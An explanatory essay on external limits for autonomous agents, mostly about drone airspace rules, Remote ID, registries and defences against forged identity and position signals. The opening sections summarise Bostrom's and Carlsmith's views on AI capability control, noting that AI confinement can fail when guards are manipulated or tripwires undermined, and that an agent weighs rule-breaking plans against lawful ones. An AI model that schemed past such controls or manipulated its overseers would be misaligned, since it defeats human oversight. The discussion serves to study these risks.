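# Limiting Autonomous Agents from the Outside: What Drone Airspace Rules Show About Permissions, Geofences and Registries

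## Two ways to keep an agent within bounds

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, can be kept away from an airport by its pilot's judgment or by its software. One pilot flies elsewhere because they know that a collision with a landing airliner could kill people. Another wants a close-up of the runway, but the drone's software compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of closed airspace and stops it at the boundary. Both drones stay out, but the two arrangements fail in different ways when someone has a strong reason to go in. The first fails if the pilot changes their mind, and the second fails if the pilot finds a way around the software.

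The same choice arises with any autonomous agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. With most drones, the agent is the pilot and the aircraft together. An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that can run code, send messages or buy things online. Its developers can try to give it internal values, which are dispositions that lead it to stay within bounds. They can also set external limits, which are constraints in its surroundings that do not depend on its values.

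Drones are useful evidence about external limits because governments and manufacturers have tried many kinds on them, on a large scale, against pilots whose motives range from innocent to hostile. But a human usually supplies the drone's goal, and any attempt to get around the limits comes from the pilot. It is therefore an open question how much of this evidence applies to AI systems that make their own plans, though human direction is a concern with AI too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes an AI system's capability to undermine human control from its "propensity to use" that capability, and includes the case in which a person designs or instructs the system to undermine control.

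### Limiting abilities and shaping motives

The best-known version of this distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of AI far more capable than people. Bostrom started from what economists call the principal–agent problem. John Danaher, in a summary of the argument for the think tank IEET, gives the example of a house-buyer (the principal) who hires someone (the agent) to view properties and negotiate. The agent wants the fee, does not have to live in the house, and can exaggerate how many houses they saw. Bostrom treated an AI's developers as the principal and the AI as the agent, and described two kinds of remedy: capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants.

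Bostrom listed four kinds of capability control, including "boxing", "stunting" and "tripwires", and had doubts about all of them. Boxing confines the AI physically or restricts the information that flows in and out, but the people who guard the box can be manipulated, and a tighter box makes the AI less useful. Stunting weakens the AI, for example with slow hardware or little data, but an AI weakened too little could overcome the handicap, and one weakened too much would be just a dull piece of software. Tripwires are monitors and tests that shut the project down when the AI crosses some line. Bostrom worried, among other things, that developers might grow impatient with repeated shutdowns and undermine the tripwires. The same concern applies to any limit that gets in the way of the people who maintain it, even when the AI is not superintelligent.

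With the fourth kind, incentives, the developers arrange the AI's environment so that cooperating is in its interest. In Bostrom's example, the AI values secret reward tokens. The first token brings 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever get, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI believes that any disobedience carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while obedience keeps the risk below 1%. Long schemes to seize more tokens later are then worth almost nothing to it, so it cooperates. Danaher found it slightly confusing to class this as capability control, since it seems to overlap with motivation selection, and the complaint is fair. Similarly, a fine for flying near an airport applies whatever the pilot wants, but it deters only pilots who mind paying it.

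*Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, lists several methods of motivation selection. Developers might write human values into the AI directly, or instruct it to work out what people value. They might give it goals that concern only a small part of the world, or start with a creature whose motives are already decent and make it more intelligent. Bostrom asked which set of methods suits a given situation, rather than choosing one family over the other. Developers could also combine methods, for example by confining an AI and giving it no motive to escape.

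Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), renamed the two approaches "option control" and "motivation control" and argued that most order in the real world comes from a mixture. Societies make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong. In his analysis, which is also helpful for drones, an agent compares its best rule-breaking plan with its best lawful one, based on the chance of success, the value of the prize, its distaste for what it must do along the way, and how much it fears failure. For a pilot outside an airport, locked software lowers the chance of success and a fine makes failure worse. A conscience increases the distaste, but no regulator can give a pilot a conscience.

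### Permissions, geofences and registries

Three devices come up again and again in attempts to limit drones and AI agents from the outside.

A permission is an authorisation for a stated action, place or resource, granted by someone other than the agent. According to *Drone Incident Management at Aerodromes* (2021), a manual from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an operator who wants to fly a drone for work at an airport normally needs authorisation beforehand. This follows a safety assessment that covers what happens if the pilot loses control, such as the drone returning automatically to its take-off point. On a computer, a user may have permission to read a file but not to change it.

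A geofence is a boundary defined by coordinates. Software compares the current position with the boundary and either enforces it or issues a warning. Marta Granados Hernández and Ronan Murphy, writing for the policy institute CEPA, explain that drone software usually checks the aircraft's GPS position against the manufacturer's database of no-fly zones.

A registry records which person or organisation is accountable for an agent or device. In the European Union, a drone user registers once with the national aviation authority and receives an operator number valid across the bloc. Car number plates are a familiar earlier example, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses them as a precedent for its proposal to link AI agents to legal identities.

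The strength of a permission, geofence or registry depends on whether it is blocking or advisory, which is hard to tell from its name. A blocking limit makes the forbidden action fail. For example, the drone stops at the line, or the computer returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. An advisory limit warns against, records or forbids the action but leaves it possible. A registry is advisory by itself, because an unregistered drone flies as well as a registered one unless something checks the register before take-off.

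European drone rules cover both warning the pilot and blocking the drone. According to the German government page *Interface for drone manufacturers*, makers of drones in EU product classes C1 to C3 must provide a function that detects a likely breach of an airspace boundary and warns the pilot before the drone enters. The pilot then decides what to do. A technical standard that the Estonian standards body EVS (2026) lists as valid from 1 April 2026 covers both this warning and geofencing. Manufacturers must provide the warning, but they can choose whether to add geofencing to block the drone. The warning can also be weaker in practice. The drone maker Parrot's *How to use the geoawareness feature in FreeFlight 7* (2023) tells pilots that the alert is on by default and that they can deactivate it.

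### Anderson's three conditions

Computer security has had a demanding standard for blocking limits since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on the security of shared computers. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine at the same time, and many of them needed to write their own programs. Its existing practice was to clear every user for the most secret material on the machine, so all users counted as equally reliable and, by definition, none was hostile. In the terms above, the Air Force was relying on internal values. Anderson found that clearing everyone was neither operationally nor economically feasible for many systems. The machines could not be relied on instead, because they gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate attempts to break through.

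Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. The monitor compares each attempt with a list of what the user running the program may do, and allows only those listed. The list specifies the kind of access, since permission to read does not include permission to write.

Anderson set three conditions for trusting such a component. First, the system must always invoke it, for every program, including the operating system. The operating system was included because, on the computers of the day, it usually ran with memory protection suspended or set to allow everything, so a user who could trick one of its service functions gained its unrestricted access. Second, the monitor must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a check that a user can alter, whether through a program or by hand. Third, it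 must be small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary. Operating systems then ran to more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate something that size. The solution was to put everything that security depended on into one small part and verify that part.

Anderson credited the underlying ideas to Butler Lampson, Graham and Denning, among others. A US government security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, still specifies a reference monitor with the same three properties in almost the same words.

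All three conditions can be applied to drones. The check must run on every flight, including flights by home-built aircraft. The pilot must not be able to replace the software or give it a false position. Someone outside the company must be able to verify the code and the map. A geofence counts as an external limit because the manufacturer wrote it and it works the same way whatever the pilot wants. But the second condition is especially hard for it to meet, because it runs on a machine that the pilot owns and can take apart, whereas Anderson's users mostly sat at terminals connected to a computer in someone else's building.

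A monitor that passed the test could still produce the wrong result, because it can only enforce the list it has, and that list may be wrong. The UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, warned in a safety notice that some manufacturers' built-in airspace data did not match the official restrictions, and that the discrepancies had contributed to incidents in which pilots were unknowingly inside restricted airspace. Anderson saw a related problem in computers. A monitor has to apply the right user's permissions, so the system around it must also control who gets in and stop one user from posing as another.

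### What an advisory limit needs

An advisory limit leaves the forbidden action possible, so it relies on enforcement after a breach. Someone has to detect the breach, identify who is responsible and respond in time, and airports have trouble with all three.

Small drones usually carry no transponder, the radio device that makes an aircraft show up on an air traffic controller's display. According to EASA, most drone sightings come from the pilots of other aircraft. Those reports are hard to confirm, and because drones look much alike, two sightings may be of the same drone or different ones. Finding the person flying the drone is even harder. EASA notes that a racing drone anyone can buy reaches 80 kilometres per hour. At that speed, it crosses a 5-kilometre protection zone in three minutes and 45 seconds.

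With so little time and nobody to call, controllers often stop the airliners, since that is the traffic they can control. In December 2018, 115 reported sightings over three days led London Gatwick to close its only runway. Airlines cancelled more than 1,000 flights during 33 hours of disruption, and the total cost may have reached €64 million. EASA estimates that even a half-hour closure costs between €325,000 and €514,000 at one of Europe's ten largest airports. Closing the runway kept aircraft away from whatever was in the sky, but the cost fell on passengers and airlines who had broken no rule.

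What "in time" means depends on the purpose. A response meant to prevent a collision has to come within those few minutes, but a fine six months later may be enough to deter the next pilot, provided that pilots expect the authorities to find them. Identifying offenders then matters more than the size of the penalty. For example, if one offender in a thousand were fined €10,000, the fine would add an average of €10 to the cost of an illegal flight, which plenty of people would pay for good footage. Deterrence is unsuitable for some harms, because no later penalty can undo them and the person responsible may be willing to accept the penalty.

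### Ignorance, carelessness and circumvention

People break airspace rules for different reasons, and a limit that stops one kind of offender may do nothing to stop another. EASA sorts offenders by intent. "Clueless" pilots do not know or understand the rules. "Careless" pilots know the rules but break them through fault or negligence. "Reckless" pilots deliberately ignore the rules for personal or professional gain, and EASA's example is the aggressive plane-spotter. Activists set out to disrupt an airport without meaning to endanger lives. The remaining offenders are criminals and terrorists.

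For judging external limits, these five groups reduce to three causes. The clueless pilot's breach comes from ignorance, and a clear warning on the screen may be all it takes to prevent it. Carelessness needs something more insistent, such as an alarm that is hard to dismiss or a boundary that stops the aircraft. The other groups can all engage in circumvention, which is deliberate action to reach a goal in spite of a limit. A warning tells them nothing they want to know. Against them a blocking limit has to meet something close to Anderson's conditions, and an advisory one has to lead to a response they fear or cannot outrun. (Equipment failure is a separate matter: an authorised drone that flies away after a fault becomes an unauthorised one without anybody choosing it.)

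Observers disagree about how much of the problem is circumvention. In their article for CEPA, Granados Hernández and Murphy cite 2,845 drone incursions around American football stadiums in the 2023 season, along with collisions and near misses elsewhere. They judge that most if not all of their examples were inadvertent. Huttunen, in *Safety and Security of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, took nearly the opposite view. Because drones already had many safeguards against accidental trespass, Huttunen argued, the bigger threat appeared to be rogue pilots who deliberately disregard the limits. Huttunen pointed to British near-miss reports in which drones were flying in clearly illegal ways. But someone who never read the rules can also fly in clearly illegal ways, and the British regulator's warning about faulty maps suggests that the safeguards were less complete than Huttunen assumed.

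Neither side can settle it from incident counts, because they don't show why the drones were where they shouldn't have been. EASA considers it very challenging to identify a drone, and harder still to establish the pilot's motive. A claim that a drone limit works may therefore be true for only some pilots. If sightings fall by half after manufacturers add a warning, the warning may have stopped nearly all the pilots who didn't know the rules and none of those determined to break them.

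## Registration and Remote ID in the United States

A police officer who sees a drone over a stadium usually cannot see who is flying it, and cannot read a number marked on a small drone in flight. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has tried to solve this with a registry and a radio message. It created an online registry for small drones in December 2015. Its rule *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires most drones to broadcast their identity, their position and the position of their operator or take-off point. The FAA compares this message, called Remote ID, to a "digital license plate".

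Registration and Remote ID are both advisory limits, whereas China has adopted a rule that unregistered drones must not fly. The American system works only if somebody receives the Remote ID message, connects it to a person and acts on it.

### What the rule requires

Drone owners must register with the FAA. The main exception is for a drone that weighs 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less and flies only for recreation, according to *Drones* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. To register, owners must give their name and contact details, which the FAA does not generally make public. The FAA had proposed a separate registration number for every drone, but after public comment it let hobbyists keep one number for all their aircraft. Owners must also supply the serial number of their Remote ID equipment, because that number links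 the radio message the equipment sends to a person.

The pilot then has three ways to comply. The simplest is to fly a "standard" drone, which has Remote ID built in. The drone broadcasts a message at least once a second from take-off to shutdown, usually over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a suitable phone nearby can pick it up. Each message contains a unique identifier, the drone's position, altitude and speed, the control station's position and altitude, the time, and whether there is an emergency. It contains no name, and the identifier is normally the drone's serial number. The rule also allows the drone to broadcast a session ID instead, which gives the pilot more privacy, but in 2024 GAO still described this as a future option.

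Owners of older or home-built drones can attach a broadcast module instead. The module sends its own serial number and the take-off point, but not the pilot's current position, so a pilot who walks away after launch is harder to find. An owner can move one module between several drones, in which case the serial number can be traced to the owner but not to a particular aircraft. A pilot using a module must keep the drone in sight.

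The third option is to fly without Remote ID inside an FAA-recognised identification area, keeping the drone within sight. Schools, universities and recognised community organisations can apply to establish these areas, which are fixed sites such as parks and fields.

Manufacturers had to comply with the Remote ID rule by September 2022 and pilots by 16 September 2023. Days before the pilots' deadline, the FAA said it might take no action against violations for another six months. It had a backlog of applications for recognised areas, and broadcast modules were in short supply. This leniency ended on 16 March 2024, more than three years after the FAA published the rule.

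### Why the FAA dropped the network version

Under the FAA's original proposal, from December 2019, drones would also have sent their details over the internet to private service suppliers, which would have collected the data and passed it on where appropriate. Police could then have looked up a flight without a receiver nearby.

The FAA received about 53,000 comments, many from hobbyists. It dropped the internet requirement, citing public opposition and technical challenges, many of which it admitted it had not foreseen. Aviation Today (2021) listed the agency's reasons as security, privacy, connectivity and regulatory difficulties. The FAA also argued that a broadcast works without an internet connection, costs less, and is less exposed to widespread failure from an attack or outage. Its estimate of the rule's ten-year net cost fell from about $582 million to $227 million, partly because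 of this change.

The drone-delivery company Wing objected that the final rule excluded a network method it considered "equally effective". The FAA expected companies to develop network versions voluntarily alongside the broadcast. But a commercial drone group told GAO that the industry was generally unwilling to do so because of problems such as signal interference.

The FAA also bars most drones from carrying transponders or ADS-B Out, which crewed aircraft use to report their positions. ADS-B Out is a radio that regularly broadcasts an aircraft's position to controllers and other pilots. The agency feared that large numbers of drones would saturate the frequencies, but that concern may have been excessive. Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, counted no more than nine drones in the air at once in the busiest areas they monitored.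 They concluded that serious interference was unlikely except around the country's busiest airports.

If Remote ID relies on broadcast alone, the message is lost unless a receiver is in range, so the system's usefulness depends heavily on how far the signal carries.

### How far the signal carries

The FAA funded the study by Wallace and colleagues, known as A50. From November 2023 to November 2024, they operated seven fixed receivers, six in Indiana (two each in Indianapolis and nearby Fishers, and one each in Columbus and Terre Haute) and one in Daytona Beach, Florida. They had wanted to monitor large hub airports but could not get access. Each receiver used a mobile connection to send the data it received to the server of Pierce Aerospace, which built the receivers.

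The receivers picked up about 6,300 flights. The team counted a new flight only when at least 20 minutes had passed since the last detection, so that a quick battery change would not turn one flight into two. The report also gives a total of 3,216 drones, but this seems to count the same drone again in each month it flew. A chart that counts each serial number once shows 1,488.

Two-thirds of the messages came from drones within a mile of the receiver, and each additional mile contributed only about 5%, which suggests that reception falls off steeply with distance. The ring between one and two miles out supplied about a thirteenth as many messages as the circle inside it. With perfect reception and evenly spread drones, the ring would have supplied three times as many as the circle, because it covers three times the area.

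Even so, these figures don't give a detection rate, because the team never flew a known drone at a known distance to see whether the receiver detected it, and drones may have been more common near the receivers. Pierce Aerospace estimates a range of about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) in towns and suburbs and 7 (13 kilometres) in the countryside. Those ranges could hold for a clear signal even if most messages come from much closer. Buildings and terrain block weak signals, and the rule sets no minimum power or range for the transmitter.

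If a receiver is dependable only within a mile, it covers just over three square miles. A city of 300 square miles would need about a hundred receivers, before allowing for overlap. Wallace and colleagues note that the United States has no consolidated network of Remote ID receivers.

Where there is a receiver, the record can be detailed. The Indianapolis data include the path and altitude of a drone that hit the city's Salesforce Tower. But such records are more useful for investigating a flight afterwards than for stopping it, because many flights are short. At least 38% of the flights in the study lasted less than five minutes, and nearly 90% lasted less than 35 minutes.

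### How many drones take part

The A50 report also shows that in April 2025, half of commercial drone registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and 31% of recreational ones (139,166 of 456,169) listed Remote ID equipment. These figures come from the FAA's registry and are easy to mistake for the share of drones that broadcast. The receivers could not have produced these figures because they count only drones that broadcast.

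The percentages depend heavily on which fleet estimate is used. The FAA's central forecast for 2025, which Wallace and colleagues reproduce in their chapter on registration rates, was about 1.03 million commercial drones and 1.85 million recreational ones. The same registrations would be 20% and 7.5% of those fleets, respectively. These percentages are not compliance rates either, because one recreational registration can cover several drones and the lightest recreational drones need no registration.

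In the same chapter, the team also judged it highly likely that the registry undercounts Remote ID equipment, since most operators seem to prefer new drones with it built in. An owner can broadcast on every flight without adding the drone's serial number to the registry, or register a module and never use it. The registry therefore shows how many owners have reported having Remote ID, but the share of drones that actually broadcast is unknown.

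Participation showed some signs of growing during the study. The share of monthly activity from drones whose model the team could not identify rose from under 10% to almost 15%. The team thinks most of these were older drones with newly attached modules, because modules were often missing from the list it used to identify models. Drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI made up 86% of the models the receivers detected, but this figure may overstate DJI's market share because the company adopted built-in Remote ID early.

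This uncertainty limits what police can infer when a drone isn't broadcasting Remote ID. Suppose that 100 drones fly near a stadium over a season, and that one pilot has disabled Remote ID to do harm. If 90 of the other 99 drones broadcast, police have ten drones to investigate. If only 50 do, police have 50 to investigate. In either case, they need radar, cameras or a human observer to notice the drones that aren't broadcasting. A determined offender might also broadcast a forged message instead of disabling Remote ID.

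### From a signal to a name

If a drone has built-in Remote ID, a police officer can sometimes find the pilot without knowing their name, because a phone app can show the position of the control station. In *Understanding Your Authority*, a guidance page for police, the FAA advises officers to keep the drone in view, interview the pilot and ask for proof of registration. It also notes that a drone's battery typically lasts 20 to 30 minutes, so the officer has about that long to reach the pilot.

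If the pilot has already left, the officer needs the registry to identify the drone's owner. GAO reported in 2024 that officers sent the Remote ID number to an agent in the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program, who checked whether the drone was registered and passed on information about the owner. The whole country had 25 of these agents, who also helped with drug and smuggling cases. They typically replied within 48 hours, while a drone's battery lasts about half an hour. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said that relying on an agent would significantly delay their response.

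The tribal, state and local agencies that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. One said that it could help with public safety but did not know how to use it in practice. GAO did not choose its interviewees to be representative, so their answers do not measure police knowledge nationwide. The FAA confirmed that it had concentrated on manufacturers and planned to decide what else to offer police after the September 2023 deadline for pilots, which partly explains why the agencies knew so little.

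To give police faster access to drone registration data, the FAA was building an interface to the data and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was building an app that officers would use to reach it. Neither agency had a timeline. The FAA had not begun testing its interface because there was no app to connect to it, and DHS had not sent a list of what police needed. GAO recommended that both agencies plan their parts of the system, and that the FAA also produce resources for police and find a way to provide live, networked data on drones.

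By January 2026, the FAA had an interface called DiSCVR (Drone Information, Safety, Compliance, Verification, and Reporting). An officer with access can enter a serial or registration number to get any matching registration record. The officer can also enter a place and a range of dates to find permissions to fly there. According to the FAA, DiSCVR does not receive Remote ID signals or detect drones, so someone must first pick up the broadcast or read the number off the aircraft. *FAA's DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight* (McNabb, 2026) describes the tool in its headline summary as connecting Remote ID broadcasts with FAA records, but the officer has to make that connection by entering the number.

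In *DiSCVR*, a trade-press article based on a 2026 conference for public safety agencies, Zoldi describes how campus police used DiSCVR to identify the operator of a suspicious drone over a university. They phoned him at home, confirmed that he had permission for a mapping flight, and closed the case without sending anyone to him. The Transportation Security Administration, which protects airports, had made about 10,000 queries and said that checks that once took hours or days now took minutes to hours. That is a large improvement if it holds elsewhere, but the report comes from an early partner in the project, and a check that takes an hour would still take longer than most drone flights.

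Access is also uneven. Zoldi reports that DiSCVR was active at 25 of the country's 78 fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. According to the FAA, most police still get the information indirectly, through a fusion centre or an FAA agent. Police who want direct access have to apply before an incident, because the five steps in the FAA's leaflet *FSLTT Law Enforcement DiSCVR API Application Process* include finding a sponsor within DHS and cannot be completed during a drone's flight.

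GAO's public list of recommendations, with entries up to May 2026, shows two complete and two open. GAO closed the one on police resources after the FAA showed it materials from a March 2026 conference where officials had demonstrated the tool. The materials show that the FAA now offers instruction, but not how many officers have received it. GAO also closed the recommendation on the FAA's interface, while noting that the Justice Department had opted out and had no direct access to the FAA's drone data. This is a significant gap because the department includes the FBI, which local police may call when they see a suspicious drone.

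The recommendations on the DHS app and on live, networked data were both still open, although DHS had expected to finish the first by 31 August 2025. The FAA had dropped the network requirement five years earlier and was still looking for a way to supply such data. It told GAO that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would provide a way forward.

Even a fast registry search may not find an owner's name. The most common model in the A50 data, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, weighs 249 grams, so someone who flies one only for fun does not have to register it. An officer can get the serial number from its broadcast, but there may be no name attached, even though the pilot has broken no registration rule. The FAA therefore warns police not to treat a missing record as proof of an unlawful flight. When a search does find a record, the registered owner may not be the person flying the drone.

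The FAA describes the main benefit of DiSCVR as ruling out drones that need no further investigation. That saves police time, and it may help them reach a registered owner who strayed into closed airspace by mistake. It helps much less against someone who enters it deliberately, who can leave the drone unregistered or disable the broadcast.

### The privacy objection

Remote ID reveals a pilot's location to anyone nearby with the right phone app. Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot and the owner of the retailer RaceDayQuads, asked the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to strike the rule down. Brennan accepted that Remote ID was appropriate for genuine safety and security concerns, but argued that this rule let the government track every pilot all the time without a warrant, violating the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Brennan also argued that the tracking could even reach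 into the home, because people sometimes fly low in a fenced back garden.

The court rejected the challenge in July 2022. Pillard (2022), writing for the court in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, saw little that was private about an outdoor drone flight. Because Brennan wanted the court to strike down the whole rule, he had to show that it would be unlawful in every application. He plainly could not, since pilots usually fly where others can see the drone, and the rule exempts flights indoors or inside a netted enclosure.

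Pillard acknowledged that surveillance of public behaviour can sometimes violate the Fourth Amendment, and gave three reasons why this rule did not. First, it made owners install a transmitter but did not authorise police to monitor them. Second, the information it revealed was brief and local: recreational pilots flew for an average of about 94 minutes a month, and the FAA had no plans to store the broadcasts. In earlier cases, by contrast, the Supreme Court had objected to police following a car by GPS for 28 days and obtaining days of a suspect's phone locations. Third, the broadcast contained no name, and only the FAA could match the serial number to the drone's owner. The FAA could share the owner's identity with police only for its own enforcement work.

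The FAA has since loosened that last restriction. The court had noted that the FAA would have to amend its privacy notice, the public statement of how it may share personal records, before police could use registration data more widely. The FAA amended the notice in September 2023. According to GAO, the FAA may now give government agencies information relevant to any civil, criminal or regulatory violation they are responsible for investigating. DiSCVR relies on this broader permission to share data.

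The argument about brief, local signals also depends on nobody collecting them. The rule still does not require the FAA to keep the broadcasts, but the seven receivers in the A50 study recorded flights for a year and sent the data to one company's server. A national network of receivers could do the same on a much larger scale, and the live data that GAO wants the FAA to provide would be even easier to gather in one place. Neither would make the rule unconstitutional, but the court expressly left room for a pilot to challenge a particular use of Remote ID, and a long, searchable record of that pilot's flights would support a stronger case than Brennan had in 2022.

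## False identity and false position signals

Drone limits rely on two inputs that people can falsify. One is the identity and position that a drone reports over Remote ID, which police compare with the registry. The other is the satellite signal that the drone uses to compute its position, which a geofence compares with its map. Spoofing means sending false data of either kind that a receiver accepts as true. A spoofer does not have to alter the registry, the map or the software, so even a check that met all of Anderson's conditions could let the wrong drone through.

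### A number plate that anyone can copy

Nothing in a standard Remote ID message proves who sent it. The FAA's original proposal would have required protection against cyber threats for both the internet connection and the broadcast. When the FAA dropped the internet connection from the final rule, it also dropped this requirement, agreeing with a hobby pilots' group that a broadcast raises no cybersecurity concerns. That reasoning holds for break-ins, because a one-way broadcast gives an intruder nothing to connect to, but it overlooks forged messages.

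Some commenters had raised the problem. Airbus's drone traffic unit wanted a minimum standard for authenticity. The company Ax Enterprize proposed a protocol that would let an observer verify that a message came from its stated sender and that the drone was in a registry. The FAA replied that these additions could be valuable in specific situations but were not essential.

The FAA also barred manufacturers from encrypting the required contents, so that any suitable phone could read them. A sender can still authenticate an unencrypted message by attaching proof of origin, and the industry's standard message format has space for this. But *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the format's optional signature scheme works only if the observer has an internet connection, and proposes an alternative.

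The rule requires manufacturers to make Remote ID equipment hard to tamper with, and the FAA cited anti-tamper stickers as a cheap way to do this. A drone with built-in Remote ID must also test the equipment before take-off and stay on the ground if the test fails, so the otherwise advisory system can block a flight in this case. In 2022, the FAA judged that hiding certain items from user input, as an industry standard did, was not enough to ensure tamper resistance, and it accepted the standard only with additions.

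These measures protect the transmitter inside a compliant drone, but a forger can use a different one. *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* (Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz, 2024) points out that an observer cannot tell whether a message came from the drone overhead, or from any aircraft at all. The document is a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical rules for the internet. Wiethuechter and Card work for Ax Enterprize, the company whose protocol the FAA had declined to require.

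The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration have since proposed cybersecurity rules for drones. According to *Hacker No Fly Zone*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the proposal concerns unauthorised access to aircraft or their disruption, including by malware, and does not set a particular standard. The proposal may not cover someone who forges identity or position signals without accessing or disrupting a drone.

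### What false messages can do

The simplest forgery is a phantom, a broadcast describing a drone that does not exist. A phantom near a runway could set off the same costly response as a real sighting, and several at once could send police in different directions.

A forger can also copy a real drone's messages. Drones broadcast their identifiers every second, so the identifiers are not secret. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data breach at DJI in 2022 exposed more than 80,000 drone IDs. Veara and colleagues describe an attacker who records a registered drone's messages during a lawful flight and replays them inside a temporary flight restriction over a stadium, so that the registered owner appears to have broken the law.

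Copying can also hide an offender. In another of their scenarios, a smuggler's drone approaches a prison while broadcasting a fabricated or borrowed identity, so guards take it for a compliant flight and delay their response. The problem is worse because the FAA chose to leave flight permissions out of the broadcast and have officials look them up from the drone's identifier. A smuggler who borrows the identifier of a drone with permission to fly there will appear to have that permission too. The campus police who used DiSCVR to clear a suspicious drone also phoned its operator, which might expose a borrowed identity that a database search alone would miss.

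Disrupted collision avoidance is more of a future danger. Drones don't have to use Remote ID to avoid each other, and one commenter told the FAA that the industry standard was meant strictly for security. But some researchers expect drones to use Remote ID for collision avoidance. Veara and colleagues simulated four drones that crossed a 40-metre square from corner to corner and steered using each other's broadcasts. When the team added five phantom drones, the original four all changed course, but none collided and all completed the mission.

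### Proving who sent a message

The usual remedy for forgery is a digital signature, which a sender computes from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. In Wiethuechter and colleagues' standard, the drone first broadcasts a chain of endorsements showing that a registry has recorded its public key. Anyone can record and replay this chain, so the drone must also sign fresh, unpredictable data, such as its latest position message, to prove that it holds the private key. They suggest that a signature should expire after about two minutes. Observers who already have the necessary keys can check the endorsements and signatures offline.

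Signatures take up space in a small message and computing time on a small chip. TBRD, the system that Veara and colleagues built, avoids much of this overhead by disclosing its keys after a delay. It adapts an older method called TESLA.

Before the flight, the pilot's phone generates a random key and feeds it into a one-way function, H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each result is the next key in the chain and goes back into the function. For example, K₃ produces K₂ = H(K₃), then K₁ = H(K₂) and K₀ = H(K₁). The phone registers the last key, K₀, with a trusted server, along with the identities of the drone and operator and the start time. The drone then uses the keys in the opposite order, starting with K₁. At one key a second, a 20-minute flight needs about 1,200 keys.

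Each broadcast contains the usual position data, a code computed from that data with the current key, and the previous second's key. An observer who receives the third message can't check it yet, because K₃ is still secret. A second later the drone discloses K₃, and the observer checks that recomputing the code with it gives a match and that applying H three times to K₃ gives the K₀ on the server. By then K₃ is useless to a forger, because the observer rejects any new message that uses a disclosed key, and nobody can work out K₄ from K₃.

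On a microcontroller of a type common in add-on Remote ID modules, computing the code took 10 milliseconds, while a digital signature took 1.2 seconds, too slow for the required rate of one message a second. TBRD added 68 bytes to each message, while the signature alone took 139. The comparison somewhat disadvantages signatures, because the team used an unusually long 512-bit key to match the theoretical strength of its own code. A shorter key would make signing faster, and a different chip might too.

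These timings came from hardware on a bench. The team also sent TBRD messages over Wi-Fi to a standard Remote ID phone app, which read them correctly. The attack test was a simulation in which drones exchanged messages over a computer network instead of a radio link. This time the team sent ten phantoms at the four drones. The simulated attacker knew how TBRD worked and could generate valid-looking keys, but could not register them with the server. The drones ignored the phantoms and kept to their routes.

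TBRD still has weaknesses. A forged message goes undetected for a second, which matters more to a drone avoiding a collision than to an officer looking up a name. If a flight outlasts its supply of keys, the drone keeps sending messages without authentication. An attacker who takes over the pilot's phone may be able to steal the keys. It also needs a trusted service that has information about every flight. This brings back part of the network arrangement the FAA abandoned, although the drone does not have to stay connected.

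Authentication would have to be compulsory to be much use against a determined offender, because if most lawful drones send unsigned messages, a forger can send one too without standing out. The internet standard lists nine states that a receiver might assign to a drone's messages, including "verified", "unverifiable" and "conflicting", and an officer would still have to decide what to do about each.

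### An authentic message can be false

A signature shows that a message came from the holder of a key and that nobody has altered it since, but the drone position it contains may still be false. Wiethuechter and colleagues call the truth of the content "a separate question" that their standard cannot address, and they encourage observers to check the content against other evidence.

One source of such evidence is the strength of the radio signal, since a signal weakens with distance. A single receiver cannot tell a weak transmitter nearby from a powerful one far away. Several receivers can compare readings, as Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, propose. They model the received power, in decibels, as

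received power = β − 10γ log₁₀(distance) + random variation

Here β depends mainly on the transmitter's power, and γ on how quickly the signal fades in the surroundings. Both are unknown, but if the drone's claimed position is true, a plot of received power against the logarithm of the claimed distance should scatter around a straight line. A false position usually makes the fit worse, and the test checks whether moving the claimed position slightly would improve it.

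A simulation of this method used six receivers in a ring of 600-metre radius and 20 messages from a moving drone. With the false alarm rate set to one in a thousand tests, the method detected 67% of false positions that were 200 metres from the true one. An older method, which estimates the drone's position and raises an alarm if it is too far from the claimed position, detected only 1%, even when allowed ten times as many false alarms.

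A bigger falsification can be harder to catch. If the drone claims to be 50 kilometres away, all six claimed distances are nearly equal because the ring is only 1.2 kilometres across, and an unusually powerful transmitter could explain most of the readings. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that, in the hardest direction, no test of this kind can use 20 messages to catch 90% of sufficiently distant false positions with one false alarm in a thousand. By their formulas, an ideal test would catch about 82% of these falsifications, but their practical test would catch only about 25%.

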